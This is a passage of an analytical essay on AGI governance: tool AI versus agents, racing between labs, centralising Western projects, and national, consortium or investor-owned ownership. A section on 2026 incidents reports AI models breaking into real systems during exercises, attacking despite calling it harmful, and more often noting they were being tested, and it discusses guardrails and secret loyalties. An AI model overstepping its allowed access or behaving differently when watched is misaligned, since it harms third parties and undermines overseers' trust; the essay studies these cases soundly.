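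The economic argument is much stronger. A machine guardrail would help because it could check actions far faster than a person, but it would still block some useful ones. Race dynamics make even a small disadvantage hard to accept. *Four visions* also warns against imagining close human supervision when asking whether AI helpers will be safe, but superhuman speed when asking whether they will be competitive, since it may not be possible to have both.

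In reply to the claim that someone would build an agent to gain power, Karnofsky argued that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too. On this view, the remedy is to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it makes tool AI depend on enforcement. Bengio and colleagues agree that only global coordination can remove the competitive pressure, and they hope coordination will be easier if a safer technology already provides many of the benefits.

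### How a predictor becomes an agent

Turning a good predictor into an agent takes little work. A user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, feeds in the results and asks again. A short program can run the whole loop. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure and propose addressing it with guardrails, security around the system and law. The mathematics does not protect against this use, since it covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor.

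*Tools want to become agents* describes a less deliberate route from tool to agent. A user asks a tool for the best plan using the resources available, and the most effective resource is often the AI itself. An honest answer would then be to run the AI as an agent. Designers could exclude such plans, but the remaining ones would often be worse.

Promoting tools could even make agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if governments restrict agents while planning tools keep improving, the agents that eventually appear will have much better planners to use. The post raises the possibility of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools instead. That would make sense only if restrictions on agents were bound to fail and the delay did little for safety. Developers now build planners and agents from the same models, so it may be too late to develop one without the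 other.

LawZero expects some people to go beyond prediction, and it is working on agentic extensions of Scientist AI in which separate code that people can inspect takes the actions and the Predictor checks them. The practical choice may therefore be between agents whose goals emerge unnoticed in training and agents whose goals people write down outside the model. The second kind would be easier to audit, but people could still give it bad goals.

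### What tools would gain and give up

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a worldwide policy of building only tools. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. By his definition, a general adviser that never acts alone would be a tool, even if it could do all cognitive work on request. He would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and hold developers strictly liable for harm only when a system combines all three properties. This liability addresses Gwern's economic argument, because developers have less reason to build agents if they must pay for the accidents agents cause.

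Aguirre expects tools to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education while people keep their place in the economy. The world would give up, at least for now, the wholesale automation of work and whatever only superintelligence could achieve. Aguirre would leave open the option of pursuing these later, once people know how to build such systems safely and have chosen together to do so. He also thinks tools could produce the beneficial technologies people expect from AGI. The main question is how much longer that would take. If tools delayed a cure by ten years, many people would die waiting, but a delay of a few months would do little harm.

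In a scenario published by the Foresight Institute, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers describe such a future, in which society scales up powerful systems with limited agency. They based it on expert interviews and meant it as plausible under certain conditions, not as a prediction. Aguirre contributed to it, so it isn't independent support for his view. It is more useful for working out what would have to go right, and the institute published forecasting questions about its milestones for this purpose.

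Tools might also be poor protection against other people's agents. Byrnes strongly doubts that humans with AI helpers could defend themselves against an autonomous AI seeking power. Bengio and colleagues accept that a safe superintelligent agent may eventually be necessary to defend against a rogue one. Keeping to tools would therefore be much safer if nearly everyone did it than if only the most careful developers did.

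### The agents of 2026

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other abilities of AI. Companies now sell autonomous agents to the public. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent in a month and a half. Gwern was right that people would want agents, but these customers aren't choosing between an agent and an equally capable adviser, and they aren't charged for the risks to everyone else.

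Some of those risks have already appeared in tests. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

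The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, when Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* describes how it later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

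So a model can rightly advise against an action and still take it, which makes its advice poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent. The result also gives some support to guardrails, since asking a separate system before each action might have stopped some of the attacks. But a guard built from a similar model could fail in a similar way, especially if its training had given it goals. The Anthropic cases illustrate why Bengio and colleagues want to limit both affordances and goals. The testers believed they had cut the models off from the outside world, but a single mistake undid that protection.

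We can't infer from these incidents how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The British test ran with internet access and without cyber safeguards, and companies find and disclose only some incidents. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

They provide even less evidence about the alternative. A system that only printed probabilities wouldn't have broken into anything, but it wouldn't have done the work either. Nobody has tested a Scientist AI on anything like the same scale. A fairer test would give the same tasks to agents with a Scientist AI guardrail and to agents with ordinary monitoring, then count the harmful actions each check missed and the useful ones it blocked.

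## One project or several

A developer that tests its agents thoroughly, or puts a strict guardrail on them, may fall behind a rival that does neither. The number of rivals therefore matters, whatever kind of AGI they are building. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, asks whether it would be good to centralise Western development by merging the projects or closing all but the leading one. It considers how this would change race dynamics, the security of the models and the concentration of power. By "Western" Hadshar and Davidson mostly mean American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it. They call the paper a rough research note, and it relies on argument rather than a quantitative model.

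### Racing between American companies

Companies may race even when racing endangers them too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model of competing labs to give two reasons. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe would ruin every lab, but each lab counts only its own loss. With three labs, each therefore ignores two thirds of the danger its speed adds.

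In the model, danger is a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower *H* by 0.083, yet no lab slows down. Impatience for profits and disregard for other labs' losses would explain passing up a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize. This result depends on Gan's assumption that labs are just sensitive enough to the prize to put half their computing power into research.

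In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an input from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast.

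A merged project with no outside rival would have the same reason to slow down as labs under a common rule. But the rule would work without a merger, which supports Hadshar and Davidson's point that regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. How much merging would help depends on how good regulation would be without a merger. The rule would have to bind every lab, because in Gan's model, when only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partially. Merging could also leave teams racing each other inside the project.

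Competition can improve safety as well as erode it. Companies have a motive to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers soon notice when an assistant lies about having finished a task, but they can't easily tell whether it will misbehave when the stakes are high, so competition probably does more for everyday reliability than for preventing loss of control. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much.

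### What a longer lead buys

The effect on racing between the United States and China could go either way. As with the coalition project that Forethought proposed, reaching AGI sooner could give the United States a lead that it could use to work on safety before building superintelligence. Hadshar and Davidson consider the period between AGI and superintelligence the crucial time to pause, because AI is then capable enough to be very dangerous and to make safety research especially valuable.

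Even a lab with a short lead could slow down substantially and still finish first. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. A lead of just over four months would be enough to make up for that delay.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show when a leader would choose to pause. Two firms improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It pauses out of self-interest, since a disaster would end its profits. Of the two strategies, only this pacing is stable at high risk, while both pacing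 and constant racing are stable at intermediate risk. At low risk, the firms just race. A firm with a lead will therefore pause only if it also thinks the danger is serious.

Pooling the computing power of several American companies could lengthen the lead, but other effects could shorten it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | US reaches AGI after | China reaches AGI after | US lead |
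|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One project, China carries on as before | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| One project, China centralises too | 18 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| One project, bureaucracy slows it down | 27 months | 30 months | 3 months |

If China centralises too, the shorter lead is only part of the loss. The United States has one month less in which to pause, and the world has six months less for safety research before AGI arrives. Bureaucracy also shortens the lead, but it gives everyone three more months before the first AGI.

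Nobody knows whether China would respond this way. President Xi Jinping said in February that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a plan to join the country's computing resources into a single grid, which is expected to take decades. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits private companies with most of China's progress and finds that China's leaders care more about industrial applications than about AGI. Several of these companies are rivals, and DeepSeek and Zhipu are each expanding to pursue AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. China could probably centralise if an American merger convinced its leaders that AGI mattered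 most, but American export controls on chips might still prevent it from catching up.

A leader must also be willing to use its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government which merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China. A national project would probably be more secretive than companies with products to sell.

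A longer lead could also make the country that is behind more reckless. In a game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments may behave differently from participants in a simple game, but the result is a reason to consider how a lead affects the country that is behind as well as the leader.

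The United States could extend its lead without merging its AI projects. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer lead over China for much the same reason, to buy time for managing risks. They also want to avoid rules that concentrate power in a few companies.

### Stealing the models

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without repeating the training. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on defending them and better access to government protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects put together.

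Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 40% chance of stealing the weights of a single project and a 25% chance for each of three separate projects. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, so the single project is safer. If government help cuts the chance to 15% for each of the three, the total falls to 39%, about the same as the single project's 40%. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several projects, though they admit they aren't security experts.

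They expect merging to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has both the skill and an unusually strong motive to steal models. A merger would therefore be more likely to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than to protect the American lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, better security is urgent, but a merger could bring the infiltrators into the single leading project.

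### How merging concentrates power

Merging the projects into one would remove rivals that have both the expertise to recognise each other's wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. It would also remove much of the pressure to sell good models cheaply. Competing companies have to offer customers something close to their best, while a single project could keep its most capable systems for itself and leave everyone else far behind.

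A single project would probably also become closer to the government, because the president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain state resources, and it and the government would be less able to check each other.

At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Hadshar and Davidson are especially concerned about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or some other small group. With fewer independent experts to examine the models, a group could more easily install such loyalties unnoticed. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in the future, and humanity would probably explore fewer ways of living.

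Good design could limit these effects. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But competing companies share their technology because they need customers, while a single project would share it only because a policy required it to. A project with enormous power might ignore that policy, and Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing plan to prevent this. They are fairly confident that merging would concentrate power, but they aren't confident about how much, since power might become considerably concentrated even with several projects.

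### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

They think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is probably net bad because it would concentrate power. They expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models, which would cancel much of the benefit. They also think regulation could control the worst racing between separate companies.

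They say this could be wrong if regulation fails, if China is unable to speed up, or if only a single project would be secure enough. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher should worry less about dictatorship by comparison. But such a person shouldn't automatically favour a merger, because a more intense race with China could increase the risk of losing control.

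They advise improving both outcomes before choosing between them, because they think a good and a bad version of either arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do. An invented example shows why this might be sensible. Suppose a well-run single project is worth 80 points and a badly run one 20, while several well-run projects are worth 75 and several badly run ones 30. If good and bad management are equally likely, the averages are 50 and 52.5, so choosing correctly gains 2.5 points. Raising the chance of good management from 50% to 60% gains 6 points with one project and 4.5 with several.

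Research on security and on detecting secret loyalties would help whether there is one project or several. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest designs that combine features of both. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, while private companies adapted and sold the models. Or several projects could remain separate but need a central body's permission to train much more capable AI. These suggestions are useful to researchers and donors, but less useful to a president who has to decide whether to merge the companies.

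### The case for a national project

The best-known case for centralising comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that even a lead of months could be decisive in a war between countries with superintelligence. According to a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and holds that "No startup can handle superintelligence." AI companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts and keep a role like that of defence contractors, according to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay. Like Hadshar and Davidson, Aschenbrenner values a long lead because it leaves room for safety, but he is more confident than they are that a national project would produce such a lead.

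Part of the argument for centralising is that the government will take over anyway, so it should prepare. Hadshar and Davidson agree that preparing would make sense if centralisation were inevitable, but they don't think it is. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each recover their costs. The government can protect its security interests through contracts. One company might get so far ahead that it effectively centralised power itself, but regulators could require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

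In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, War on the Rocks). The government still hasn't merged the AI companies into one project. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and his forecast of a national project is a political one.

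Another argument for fewer projects, which doesn't depend on China, is that each project that builds AGI might build a misaligned one. If, for illustration, each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real risks aren't independent, since the companies use similar methods, so the total would be lower. But more projects also mean more chances that one of them learns how to align AGI reliably and shows the others. The strength of the argument depends on whether a single misaligned system could do irreparable harm while other people had aligned ones. The argument is strong if attack is much easier than defence, as Barnett and Scher suspect for biological weapons.

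### The case for several centres of power

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, argues that people notice the dangers of many AI developers more readily than the dangers of one. A single project can fail all at once and is an obvious target for attack or extortion. Internal competition for control would favour ruthless people. Fewer outsiders would probably test its models for deception, and rival states that feared a takeover might strike first. The post also lists the risks of spreading AI widely, including easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concludes only that futures with many developers deserve more attention.

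But having several companies doesn't guarantee that power is widely spread. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. The objection is serious, but nationalising the companies into one project would leave even fewer people in control unless courts and legislators could restrain it. Two or three well-regulated projects might keep each other's leaders in check while racing less than six would.

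### What a single project should keep in reserve

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make an American government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Above all, the paper argues, the project's leaders should remain able to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. To do that, they would need evidence about how hard alignment is, procedures for stopping, and a plan for what to tell China afterwards.

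Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model couldn't manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before each major stage, such as using a new model inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. A board of technical experts, given legal powers by Congress, would then have to approve the safety case by a supermajority.

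Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the people who estimate risks and those who track China's progress to work separately from the people building AGI, who could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. Another team would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, so that a pause could lead to an agreement. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research, because development 30 times faster might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

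A single project could apply one set of stopping rules without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following these rules would delay AGI. A government that had merged its companies to win a race might not tolerate the delay. The proposal includes an emergency plan for an attempted coup by insiders but otherwise does not address power concentration, the danger Hadshar and Davidson weigh most heavily.

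### What governments did in 2026

In 2026 the American government gained more control over the companies without merging them. By March the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to accept government contracts, against Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* report relayed by SoylentNews. Around the same time, Sam Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project, but that nationalisation didn't seem very likely. In June the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over a cybersecurity concern. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how America's allies lost access as a side effect that officials hadn't seriously considered.

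In late September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). President Trump then formed a "Super Intelligence Force", which told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan accepts that audits could reduce risk, but in the model they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster.

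Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing proposals for independent safety assessments of advanced AI. The proposals would regulate several companies rather than merge them. But a government that can shut down the leading model at short notice already has some of the power that Hadshar and Davidson feared a merger would give it. Power may therefore be more concentrated than it looks from the number of companies.

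## Government, international or investor-owned development

Even if there were only one AGI project, it could belong to the American government, a group of governments or shareholders all over the world. Most proposals for ownership copy an older institution. A national project would follow the Manhattan Project, in which one government paid for the atomic bomb, directed the work and kept the result. A research body shared by many governments would follow CERN, the European physics laboratory. A consortium would follow Intelsat, through which governments invested in a satellite network and earned returns on it. In the remaining model, which is closest to what exists now, companies build AGI and investors from any country can buy shares in them.

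### National projects and a CERN for AGI

A national project would give most of the world's population no ownership or influence. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calculates that this share would be 95.8% for an American project. Most Americans might not have much influence either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, did not find out until after President Roosevelt's death.

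An international AGI project modelled on CERN would divide influence more fairly among countries, and rival great powers might find it easier to accept. But it would struggle to keep its models from spies, because its staff would come from dozens of countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN can be open because a leaked result in fundamental physics harms nobody. Governments would also have to pay for the whole project, and negotiating the treaty could take years. Bostrom doubts that any version governments would accept today would be big enough to get far ahead of everyone else. Without that lead, the project would need a ban on outside projects, which is hard to enforce whoever owns the permitted one.

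Testing a project on a small scale first can reduce the risk of a bad design. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States with its allies. The second phase of his plan is a pilot project, whose results would guide a gradual increase in investment. It would absorb the remaining projects only later, and agreements with adversaries would come last. Governments would learn whether they can run such a project before they depend on it, but companies would keep racing in the meantime.

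### MacAskill's consortium

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wrote the proposal for a coalition of democracies, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". He ranks the project's goals. Governments must be willing to agree to it. It should have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so it can slow down at dangerous moments, favour helpful uses over military ones and protect its models more easily. No single country should control superintelligence. Countries outside the project should benefit from it, so they have less reason to steal models or race. Finally, the project should avoid settling major questions permanently. MacAskill thinks most of the gain comes from the monopoly and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

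MacAskill's proposed founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan is essential to that industry too, but he leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to found the project with it.

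The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Companies would get a share of profits but no votes.

Members' votes would depend on their equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what limits to put on its instructions, such as preventing the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

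How much this restrains the United States depends on details MacAskill doesn't settle. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others to reach two thirds, nearly everything the other founders hold. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the threshold applied only to shares that can vote, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would reach two thirds alone. Only the rule about six of the nine founders would then prevent it from deciding alone, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that rule.

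He prefers democracies partly because few of their leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader is less likely to want that than a leader picked at random. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be below 0.1%. This reasoning works if each leader has one vote. If one leader holds 52% of the votes, that leader decides every ordinary question, and the others' good intentions matter only for decisions that need their consent.

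As further safeguards, the project would give the leaders of each founding country a switch that shuts down the data centres, and would put half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. The encryption may matter more than the switches, because shutting down a data centre doesn't recover a model that someone has already copied.

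The switches would be harder for a hostile intelligence service to abuse if no government could use them alone. Bostrom describes a way to arrange this for a company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough countries sent them signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would stop only if at least six countries withheld theirs.

Countries outside the project could stay in good standing if they launched no cyberattacks on members and did no very large training runs without permission. They would receive their share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Outside countries that did not meet the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one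 due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

### Compared with the alternatives

MacAskill sets an international project against three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Lower risk of an AI-backed dictatorship; more legitimacy; a formal share of the benefits for other countries is likelier; possibly a longer lead, with more room to pause and less pressure to build dangerous weapons | More bureaucracy, so competitors might overtake it or incompetence might lead to an AI takeover; more participants, so secrets are harder to keep |
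| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is likelier, so less racing and more time to deal with misalignment; government help might improve security | More centralised, so more room to abuse power and less innovation |
| A global project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; China is less likely to join, so racing or conflict is likelier |

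MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the best of the feasible options. His main doubts are that it would be so unusual, that bureaucracy might lead to bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. His colleagues Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging the Western projects because of the last concern. MacAskill responds to it with the rules that require other countries' consent, so his case depends on how strong those rules are.

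Getting the United States to join would also be difficult. Partners could share the cost, which MacAskill expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They could promise the United States first claim on new chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment and close their markets to American AI. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but they would become more credible if governments believed that AI was about to improve explosively and that whoever achieved this first could disempower the rest. MacAskill thinks American leaders probably won't believe this, but he still thinks a detailed plan is worth having in case opinion changes suddenly.

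### What the history of Intelsat shows

The United States could have built a satellite network without partners. It had a large technical lead, and COMSAT, the satellite company Congress created in 1962, easily raised $200 million from investors. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government chose a shared system mainly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War, and also to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

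In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to build a satellite network. The first satellite went up a year later, and by 1969 the network covered every continent. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not reached a decision after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the United States. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

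This history shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its control of a commercially and strategically valuable technology. It also shows that a small group can agree quickly, in this case after two years of negotiations. Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

Intelsat is much weaker evidence that the United States would share control of AGI. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellite communications to shrink. The allies accepted a small say at first because the agreements promised new negotiations, in which they would be stronger, and the 1973 terms capped the American share of votes at 40%. With AGI, the American lead could grow instead. A promise to renegotiate five years after AGI would be worth little if the United States no longer needed anyone's cooperation by then.

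AGI would also matter far more to armies than communication satellites did. Companies own today's chips, whereas the American government owned the rockets in the 1960s. Intelsat faced a weak rival in the Soviet Union, which had little need for an international network and didn't launch its own until 1971. Even a strong rival would only have taken customers from Intelsat, while a reckless rival in AGI could cause a catastrophe.

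Allies would be in a stronger position in an AGI project than they were in Intelsat, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, whereas it depended on nobody for satellite technology. Forethought thinks this could make an agreement more attractive but slower to negotiate. It doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, or that an international project is the right approach.

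### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

Intelsat also influenced which technology came first. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and suited the busy routes between rich countries. The government pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which worked with simpler ground stations and could serve poorer countries. An international AGI project might steer development in the same way.

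Most proposals for an international AI project would bring all frontier AI into the project and restrict all of it. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill objects that this would also hold back AI that helps people handle AI's dangers. Applying the idea of differential technological development within AI, he would restrict mainly AI that can do AI research and would promote abilities such as forecasting and careful ethical reasoning.

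Under the treaty he drafted, members could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model only if the project approved and inspectors verified that the training didn't give the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. Companies could continue all their other work, which might make them less hostile to the project and give other countries less reason to race.

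Forethought accepts that selective restriction might make the dangerous capabilities slightly riskier, but suggests that the benefits could be worth it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a complete ban on outside development leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI and an independent 10% chance of catastrophe from people handling the transition badly. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. If selective restriction raised the first risk to 11% but better advice cut the second to 7%, the chance would be 0.89 × 0.93, or about 83%. With the second risk at 7%, selective restriction would be the better policy unless the first risk rose above about 13%.

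In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill says he is uncertain whether anyone could restrict capabilities so selectively. The doubt is serious because the skills overlap. Writing software to train an AI uses general programming skills, and a model that can plan experiments in chemistry can probably plan some in machine learning. The restriction would also have been easier to introduce a few years ago. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so developers would have to remove abilities they already use and sell.

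### Companies open to investors worldwide

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, companies develop AGI, but ownership is meant to be widely spread. In his fullest example, one American company lists on the stock market and people around the world buy its shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each. Charities hold some of the stock, and the company strengthens its board beyond what is normal for a large corporation. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and takes no position on which version is better.

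Different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders and other key parties might receive Class C.

The American government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a product or training a more advanced model. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. If AI developed too fast for ordinary regulation, officials might work inside the company or meet its leaders regularly. At the extreme, the government and the company could form a partnership.

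The model relies on property rights, which courts already know how to enforce. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to resist a seizure, and rival countries would gain from the project's success. Bostrom accepts that this isn't enough to make rivals abandon their own projects today, especially since the United States might refuse to sell them the best systems, but he thinks it might make them rush somewhat less.

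In a later version of the paper, Bostrom argues that foreign countries could rely on shares more than on a treaty. A new American law can override a treaty within the United States, but the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue. He notes exceptions, such as the cancellation of gold clauses in the 1930s and freezes on foreign assets during national security crises. These exceptions weaken the argument considerably, because the arrival of AGI is likely to look like a national security crisis.

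The model is meant to last only until superintelligence, and its supporters wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. But a consortium has a clear tax advantage for other countries. Its members could keep their shares of the profits free of US tax, whereas the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

### Does owning shares mean having control?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to argue that open investment is fairer than a national project. The coefficient runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and the rest have none, it is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

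Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. He adjusts the figure for all wealth, 0.89, upward because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares.

So open investment scores better than a national project, though both scores indicate extreme inequality. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further. But by the same formula, open investment has no advantage over a coalition. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have roughly 9% of the world's people, and a project owned equally by all those people would score about 0.91.

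A larger weakness is that Bostrom treats the comparison as covering influence as well as money, but shares measure a claim on profits, and votes can be distributed very differently. In a hypothetical company with 90 Class A shares, nine Class B and one Class C, the Class C share would be 1% of the stock but, under Bostrom's voting weights, would carry 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or 85%.

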